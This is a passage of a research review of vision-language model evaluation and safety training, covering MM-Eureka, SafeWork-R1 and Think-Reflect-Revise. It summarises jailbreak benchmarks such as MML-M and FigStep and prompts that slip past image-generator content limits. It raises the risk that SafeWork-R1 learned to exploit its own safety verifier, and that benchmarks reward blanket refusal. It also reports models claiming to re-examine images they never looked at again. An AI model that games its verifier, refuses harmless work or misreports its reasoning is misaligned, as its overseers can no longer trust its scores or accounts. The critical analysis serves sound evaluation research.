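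| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.04 | 82.36 | 85.17 | 26.10 | 70.77 | 75.91 |
| InternVL-2 | 78.00 | 86.78 | 88.17 | 36.33 | 54.49 | 68.15 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 73.82 | 78.30 | 83.06 | 22.88 | 41.88 | 64.03 |

Distraction is probably the main cause of the falls in accuracy, rather than the removal of memorized items. On part of SEED-Bench, another benchmark, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 77.59% to 70.91% with an object added to the images, but rose slightly to 78.11% with one removed. If memory of the exact image mattered a lot, removing an object should have lowered accuracy too, though this isn't conclusive because most of the picture is still there. The method reduces overlap with training data, but the results are better evidence about robustness than about how much contamination had inflated the old scores.

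The test also depends on the judge rejecting rewrites that change a question's answer. To illustrate rephrasing, Yang and colleagues turn "How does photosynthesis work?" into a researcher's question about the differences between its light-dependent and light-independent reactions, which has a different answer. If the judge accepts rewrites like this, models lose marks for answering correctly. The team did have people check the judge's decisions.

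Rephrasing lowered GPT-4o's average score on SEED-Bench by only 1.7 points. But an average can stay nearly the same even when many answers change, because new errors and new correct answers cancel out. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested text-only models and found that their answers to about 15% to 30% of questions changed across paraphrases.

### Reliability in current models

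In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues applied a similar idea to much stronger models in *Humanity's First Exam*. The Google team wrote 544 elementary prompts in families of four, each family testing one simple skill in slightly different ways. For one prompt, the model has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign.

The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this measure, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Some of this gap is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent attempts all right only 89% of the time. The gap still matters to anyone who wants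 to automate a task, and a single-try score doesn't show it.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. So the weakness that Shao's benchmarks showed in 2024 has shrunk a great deal but remains. The comparison is loose because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting prompts that at least one of five recent models had answered incorrectly at least once.

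They also dealt with contamination differently from Vision-Language Bootstrapping, by writing new questions and publishing only about a fifth of them. This avoids the need for an AI judge but takes more human work. Vision-Language Bootstrapping alters old items instead, which can be repeated whenever a benchmark becomes too easy.

### MM-Eureka

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a text-only model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first imitating worked examples. During training, its answers became longer and it began to stop and correct itself, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". Several groups then tried to reproduce this with images. In March, Meng, Du and colleagues (2025) reported success in *MM-Eureka*.

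MM-Eureka started from InternVL 2.5 models, which Shao had also co-authored. Shao is last of MM-Eureka's 14 authors and one of its two corresponding authors. Shao is also last author of MMT-Bench and MMIU, and Fanqing Meng, who had worked on LVLM-eHub as an intern, is a joint first author of all three papers. Shao very likely supervised this line of work.

The verifier is a pair of fixed rules:

$$r = r_{\text{accuracy}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{format}}$$

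The first term is the usual reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second is 1 if the model puts its reasoning and its answer in the required places, and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for a model that already followed instructions and 1 for one that didn't. Meng and colleagues chose rules over a trained reward model because the model being trained can exploit a reward model more easily.

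The model wrote eight answers to each question. Each answer's advantage was its score minus the average score of the other seven, which is like GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. If two of the eight answers are right and all eight have the correct format, each right answer gets an advantage of 1 − 1/7 = +0.86 and each wrong one gets 0 − 2/7 = −0.29.

The team collected 75,514 questions on charts, science and school mathematics. They dropped those that a program couldn't mark reliably, such as proofs, and those that the starting model got right in all eight attempts or in none, which left 54,931. Training on unfiltered data was unstable. Answers became longer only when the team removed the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

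The main results are averages over five mathematics benchmarks for models with about 8 billion weights:

| Model | Training examples | Average |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B, the starting model | – | 31.3 |
| The same, fine-tuned on the MM-Eureka questions | 54,000 | 25.5 |
| The same, trained on better and worse answers | 1 million | 30.0 |
| MAmmoTH-VL-8B, fine-tuned on worked solutions | 12 million | 32.4 |
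| MM-Eureka-8B | 54,000 | 33.0 |

MM-Eureka used far less data than competing models, but it gained only 1.7 points over its starting model. On the team's own 500-question K12 test, it gained 2.2 points, or 11 questions. The comparison with fine-tuning is also a little unfair, because the questions came without worked solutions, leaving the fine-tuned model only final answers to imitate.

After training on 9,300 school questions, a larger model with 38 billion weights improved from 38.2% to 46.4% on the K12 test and from 28.7% to 37.3% on olympiad problems. Its score fell by a point on MathVision, a set of competition problems with images. An 8-billion-weight model without instruction training did not improve steadily when the team trained it the same way.

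In an independent test, a later version of MM-Eureka outperformed the model it was built on, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025), from a group that includes researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reports averages on four mathematics benchmarks of 53.58 for MM-Eureka and 49.47 for the Qwen model. The same group reached 55.66 by fine-tuning on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, so skipping that step probably lowers performance.

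### The dispute over "aha moments"

Meng and colleagues also reported a "visual aha moment", in which the model used phrases such as "Upon closer inspection", went back to the image for more clues, and then corrected its answer. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) made a similar claim about a smaller model the same month. The MM-Eureka evidence was a handful of examples, and the team didn't count how often this happened or check how often it had happened before training.

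*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) showed that the model DeepSeek started from produced self-corrections before any reinforcement learning. The Shanghai Jiao Tong group found the same for images when they searched answers to MathVision problems for words like "re-check". Training roughly doubled the frequency of these words, from 6.07 for Qwen2.5-VL to 11.98 for the MM-Eureka version built on it.

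The answers with these words were also no more accurate, at 20.17% for the Qwen model and 18.68% for MM-Eureka. The phrases therefore can't be taken as a sign of better reasoning. This doesn't prove that reflection is useless, because a model may reflect mostly on problems it finds hard, and MM-Eureka may have been reflecting on a different set of problems.

Later evidence mostly supports the sceptical view. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) studied more than a million reasoning traces and found that changes of approach partway through were rare, didn't become more common with training and seldom improved accuracy, but that prompting a model to reconsider when it was uncertain did help. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) gives some support to the other side. In two models, reflection was more common in answers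 that training had corrected than in answers that had been right all along. But those models had learned by imitating text, so the result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) notes a report of self-verification emerging in a model with a trillion weights, though the report included no measurement of how often the untrained model did it.

A vision-language model may also write that it is looking at the image again without taking any new information from it. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* with 800 pairs of nearly identical images that have different correct answers. After a model had reasoned about one image, the researchers swapped in the other, added a line such as "Wait, let me check the image again", and let the model continue.

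Most models kept answering as if the image hadn't changed. The largest Qwen3-VL reasoning model scored 88.8% when it was given the second image from the start, but 34.1% after a swap. Reasoning models did worse than ordinary ones. The 32-billion-weight reasoning version lost 48.3 points, while its non-reasoning counterpart lost 17.9. The largest model could detect the difference, since its score recovered to 85.4% when a user asked for the re-check in a separate message. This isn't a direct test of Shao's work, because the researchers wrote the "wait" line themselves and didn't test MM-Eureka. But it is a good reason to doubt any claim that a model has re-examined an image if the only evidence is the model's wording.

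Models may need specific training to do real re-examination. *VL-Rethinker* (2025) found that reinforcement learning alone produced little self-reflection, and added a prompt to rethink at the end of the model's answers during training. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025) went further and rewarded models for attending to the image, which improved their scores, though only in models of up to 7 billion weights. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found that models still checked the image less and less as their reasoning went on.

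## What has Shao contributed to the safety of vision-language models?

Shao's main contributions to safety are two training projects from 2025. Shao was one of nine core leads of SafeWork-R1, a large project at Shanghai AI Laboratory, and a corresponding author of Think-Reflect-Revise, a smaller project that trains a model to check its first answer and rewrite it. Both projects produced much higher scores on safety benchmarks. It is less certain how much safer the models became, because most of the benchmarks can't distinguish good judgement from a habit of refusing, and in some tests the grader was an AI model that had also guided the training.

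### ImplicitBench and B-AVIBench

Shao's earlier safety papers tested existing models. *Position* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ImplicitBench, a set of more than 2,000 image-generator prompts that hint at something without naming it. One harmless prompt describes towering ancient structures in the desert near Cairo without using the word "pyramid". Other prompts hint at celebrities, or at content that the generators should refuse to draw. Yang and colleagues found that such hints could get past the content limits of most generators they tested. Shao is fourth of the ten authors.

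*B-AVIBench* (2024) tests 16 vision-language models, including two closed commercial ones, on images and text that an attacker has altered to provoke wrong, unsafe or harmful answers. The attacks are "black-box", meaning the attacker needs no access to the model's internals. dblp lists Shao as second of eight authors on the 2025 journal version.

### SafeWork-R1

*SafeWork-R1*, a technical report from July 2025, takes its aim from the laboratory's "AI-45° Law", which holds that safety should rise in step with capability. On a graph of safety against capability, a developer's models would move along a 45-degree line. This is a goal rather than an empirical law, and it is hard to test exactly because the slope depends on which benchmarks are used to measure safety and capability.

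As a core lead, Shao was responsible for "a major workstream". The report doesn't match leads to workstreams, but Shao's was probably reinforcement learning, because the project's main training algorithm, CPGD, comes from a 2025 paper by seven people including Shao. Six of the seven had also worked on MM-Eureka. Four people ranked above the core leads: Bowen Zhou as scientific director, Chaochao Lu as technical lead, and Jing Shao and Yingchun Wang as co-leads. Wenqi Shao is also listed as a contributor to *Agent DoG*, a January 2026 project from the laboratory that trained models to inspect an AI agent's whole sequence of actions and diagnose where a risk came from, how the agent went wrong and what harm could follow.

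A program can mark a mathematics answer but can't easily tell whether advice is dangerous, so the team trained three models as verifiers. The safety verifier is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 45,000 human-labeled image-and-text examples and other data. The labels distinguish several kinds of safe answer, such as a refusal or an answer with a warning, and include a category for unnecessary refusals. The value verifier rates answers to moral and social questions as "good" or "bad". The knowledge verifier penalizes lucky guesses. It was trained to favor correct answers that a model gave consistently when asked the same question repeatedly.

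Training had four stages:

1. The model imitates long worked reasoning from stronger models.
2. Reinforcement learning first improves general ability, then trains safety, values and general ability together. The team chose this order because models tended to forget safety training when they later practised harder tasks.
3. Further reinforcement learning encourages shorter reasoning. For each general question, the method sorts the model's answers by length. A correct answer in the longer half loses 0.025 from its advantage. If the longer half has an average reward of 0.8, every answer in the shorter half gains 0.02.
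4. The model learns to search the web and state how confident it is. Training gives more weight to reliability whenever reliability falls below a target of 0.9.

The last stage raised average accuracy on four search benchmarks from 26% to 43% and cut the share of confident but wrong answers from 43% to 8%. GPT-4.1 was more accurate, at 49%, but was confidently wrong 46% of the time.

### SafeWork-R1's results and who judged them

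The headline result is an average improvement of 46.54% on safety benchmarks over Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the Alibaba model that the team started from, and 13.45% on seven general benchmarks. The main safety comparison gives these rates, in per cent:

| Benchmark | What it contains | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SafeWork-R1 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Harmful requests with related images | 70.4 | 92.0 | 78.2 |
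| MSSBench | The same request in safe and dangerous settings | 53.8 | 74.8 | 69.1 |
| SIUO | Harmless text and images that are risky together | 38.2 | 90.5 | 92.9 |
| XSTest-Safe | Harmless questions that sound dangerous | 91.2 | 99.2 | 96.4 |
| Average | | 63.4 | 89.2 | 84.1 |

The average rose by 25.8 percentage points, a relative gain of about 41%, so the 46.54% must also be a relative gain, presumably over a slightly different set of tests. Half of the 25.8 points comes from SIUO, which has only 167 items.

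Reasoning improved along with safety, and the average score on five general reasoning benchmarks rose from 61.2% to 68.9%. But the score on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 86.3% to 74.9%. The report calls this "no significant drop", which is hard to accept for a loss of 11.4 points.

AI models did much of the grading. GPT-4o graded responses to XSTest, and a purpose-built scoring model graded responses to FLAMES, a Chinese-language test of values. The FLAMES score rose from 39.1% to 65.3%. *SafeWork-R1* does not name a judge for the other three benchmarks in the table.

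The laboratory used its own safety verifier to score responses to jailbreak attempts. The share rated harmless rose from 79.4% to 95.4% for single-message attacks and from 60.6% to 90.2% for attacks spread over a conversation. This is a weak test because training had rewarded the model for high scores from the same verifier, so the model may have learned to exploit the verifier's errors as well as to meet its standards. The verifier matched the correct labels 85.7% of the time on the laboratory's own test set. When team members read some of the conversations, they found harmful content that the verifier had not scored as very harmful.

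The report also describes safety "aha moments", a claim similar to the one about MM-Eureka. The team measured how much information the model's internal activations shared with a safe reference answer, and found sudden peaks at words such as "remember" and "avoid". This is better evidence than a few selected quotations because it comes from inside the model. However, safe reference answers probably contain many such words, so the peaks may partly reflect shared vocabulary. The measurement also doesn't show that the peaks cause safer answers.

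### Think-Reflect-Revise

Some of the best evidence of SafeWork-R1's limits comes from the same laboratory. In *Think-Reflect-Revise*, Weng, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the model's 7-billion-parameter version on MML-M, a jailbreak that disguises harmful requests in images, and found that only 12.5% of its answers were safe. Shao is fourth of the paper's five authors and one of its two corresponding authors. Weng and Lu had also worked on SafeWork-R1.

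They attribute this to SafeWork-R1 reasoning once and then answering. A disguised request may look harmless, but the harm is often obvious in the answer. They therefore trained models to write a first answer, reflect on whether it breaks a safety policy, and then write a revised answer, which is the only one users see.

To make training examples, the team had GPT-5 draft a policy for each category of harm, stating what a model may and may not produce, and people reviewed the drafts. A larger Qwen model then answered each request, compared its answer with the policy and revised the answer. The team allowed up to five attempts and discarded examples that were still unsafe or wrong. This produced 5,000 examples, but the paper lists them as 3,000 safety and 2,000 general examples in one place and the reverse in another. The trained model's instructions don't include the policy, so it has to rely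 on what it learned from the examples.

Reinforcement learning came next, using the reward model and training data from SafeWork-R1. For safety questions, the main reward is

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 0.3\,R_s(a_1) + 1.0\,R_s(a_2)$$

where $R_s$ is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, $a_1$ is the first answer and $a_2$ the revision. GRPO then turns these rewards into advantages. Suppose a model makes four attempts at one question, all in the correct format:

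| First answer | Revised answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1.3 | +1.25 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 1.0 | +0.67 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.3 | −0.67 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 0 | −1.25 |

The revision matters most, but the model earns no extra reward for deliberately writing a bad first answer and then correcting it. For general questions, the reward also covers accuracy and helpfulness, and a bare refusal earns no helpfulness reward.

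The table shows safe response rates for models with 7 billion weights. MSR-Align is an earlier dataset of safety reasoning, which Weng and colleagues used to fine-tune the same starting model. FigStep is another image-based jailbreak.

| Model | MSSBench | SIUO | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | MML-M | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.7 | 30.8 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 6.5 | 42.8 |
| SafeWork-R1-7B | 65.1 | 77.4 | 88.3 | 93.2 | 12.5 | 67.3 |
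| MSR-Align | 63.4 | 70.7 | 98.2 | 99.6 | 53.7 | 77.1 |
| Think-Reflect-Revise | 65.6 | 76.2 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 97.0 | 87.7 |

The rise from 42.8% to 87.7% is large, but the lead over MSR-Align depends heavily on one test, MML-M. The lead averages 10.6 points across all five tests and 2.4 points without MML-M. For a model with 32 billion weights, the lead was 4.9 points with MML-M and about zero without it. Think-Reflect-Revise therefore improves on MSR-Align mainly against one kind of disguised request. That is still useful, since MSR-Align stopped only about half of those attacks.

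The model does correct itself. On MML-M, fewer than 40% of its first answers were safe, compared with more than 90% of its revisions. This is stronger evidence of self-correction than the MM-Eureka team had. Most of the skill seems to come from imitation, since fine-tuning on the 5,000 examples alone gave 90.5% on MML-M, while reinforcement learning alone gave 59.5%. However, the harmful first answer stays in the output. A company can hide it from its users, but someone running the model on their own computer could read it.

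Training largely preserved general ability. The smaller model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 51.4% to 52.3%. The larger model's average fell by 0.7 points, and its score on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, fell by 4 points.

The outputs are also longer. On MML-M they averaged 1,380 tokens, compared with 492 for the starting model and 846 for SafeWork-R1-7B. On FigStep they were five times as long as the starting model's. SafeWork-R1's third stage, by contrast, was based partly on the idea that shorter reasoning is safer. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a long explanation and a separate check of a finished answer serve different purposes, but neither paper compares them directly.

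Weng and colleagues don't name the judge that graded the test answers. If it was SafeWork-R1's verifier, which had supplied the training rewards, the scores may be too high. The choice of judge could also explain why the 7-billion-parameter SafeWork-R1 scored 84.2% on SIUO in its own report but 77.4% in Weng and colleagues' tests.

### What the safety benchmarks measure

A model that refused every request would score 100% on four of these five tests, because SIUO contains only unsafe items and the jailbreak tests consist of harmful requests. It would score about 50% on MSSBench, for an average of 90%, which is higher than Think-Reflect-Revise's. The trained model still answers general questions, so it clearly doesn't refuse everything. But those questions are mostly about science and mathematics, so they don't show whether it has become too cautious with harmless requests that sound dangerous.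 The evidence on this is stronger for SafeWork-R1, which scored 99.2% on XSTest-Safe.

MSSBench is the only one of the five that requires a model to tell safe situations from dangerous ones. In one example, a user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains. The photo shows either a rail yard from above or a view from the track, and the model should give a warning only in the second case. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026), a November audit of several such benchmarks, reports that MSSBench has problems of its own.

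Barrios and Barrios found that image size predicts many of the answers in MSSBench's chat section, the only part SafeWork-R1 and Think-Reflect-Revise used. The safe pictures came from a standard photo collection and the dangerous ones from the web, where images tended to be larger. A rule that labels a picture dangerous if its longer side exceeds 640 pixels is right 82.3% of the time. Of seven commercial models from 2026, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 88.4%.

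SafeWork-R1's 74.8% and Think-Reflect-Revise's 65.6% are both below 82.3%, but the comparison is loose because the audit mostly scored one-word verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe", while the benchmark normally uses a judge to assess full answers. There is also no evidence that Shao's models used the shortcut. When Barrios and Barrios made all the images the same size, the results of the two open models that were best at ranking dangerous scenes above safe ones barely changed. The audit therefore weakens MSSBench as a test of visual judgement, but it doesn't show that these gains are false. A fairer test would be to run both of Shao's models on the audit's corrected set of 88 image pairs, on which the size rule does no better than chance.

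Barrios and Barrios gave two small models ordinary requests that didn't mention safety, and three AI judges recorded whether each answer flagged any risk. One model flagged 55% of dangerous scenes and 45% of safe ones, and the other flagged about a quarter of each. A warning is therefore poor evidence that a model has noticed a specific danger. This matters for SafeWork-R1 because its developers observed that it tends to add more warnings than other models. Their report gives only a combined score for MSSBench's safe and dangerous halves. Separate scores would help show whether the model adds warnings in the right places.

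The audit doesn't cover MM-SafetyBench, FigStep or MML, so it has no bearing on the large gain on MML-M. In *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) screened MM-SafetyBench's items by hand for a new benchmark. They kept only 430, and dropped those whose image and text together failed to convey a dangerous intent. Unclear requests are easy to answer safely, so Think-Reflect-Revise's score of 99.9% on MM-SafetyBench may overstate how well it handles real attempts to cause harm.
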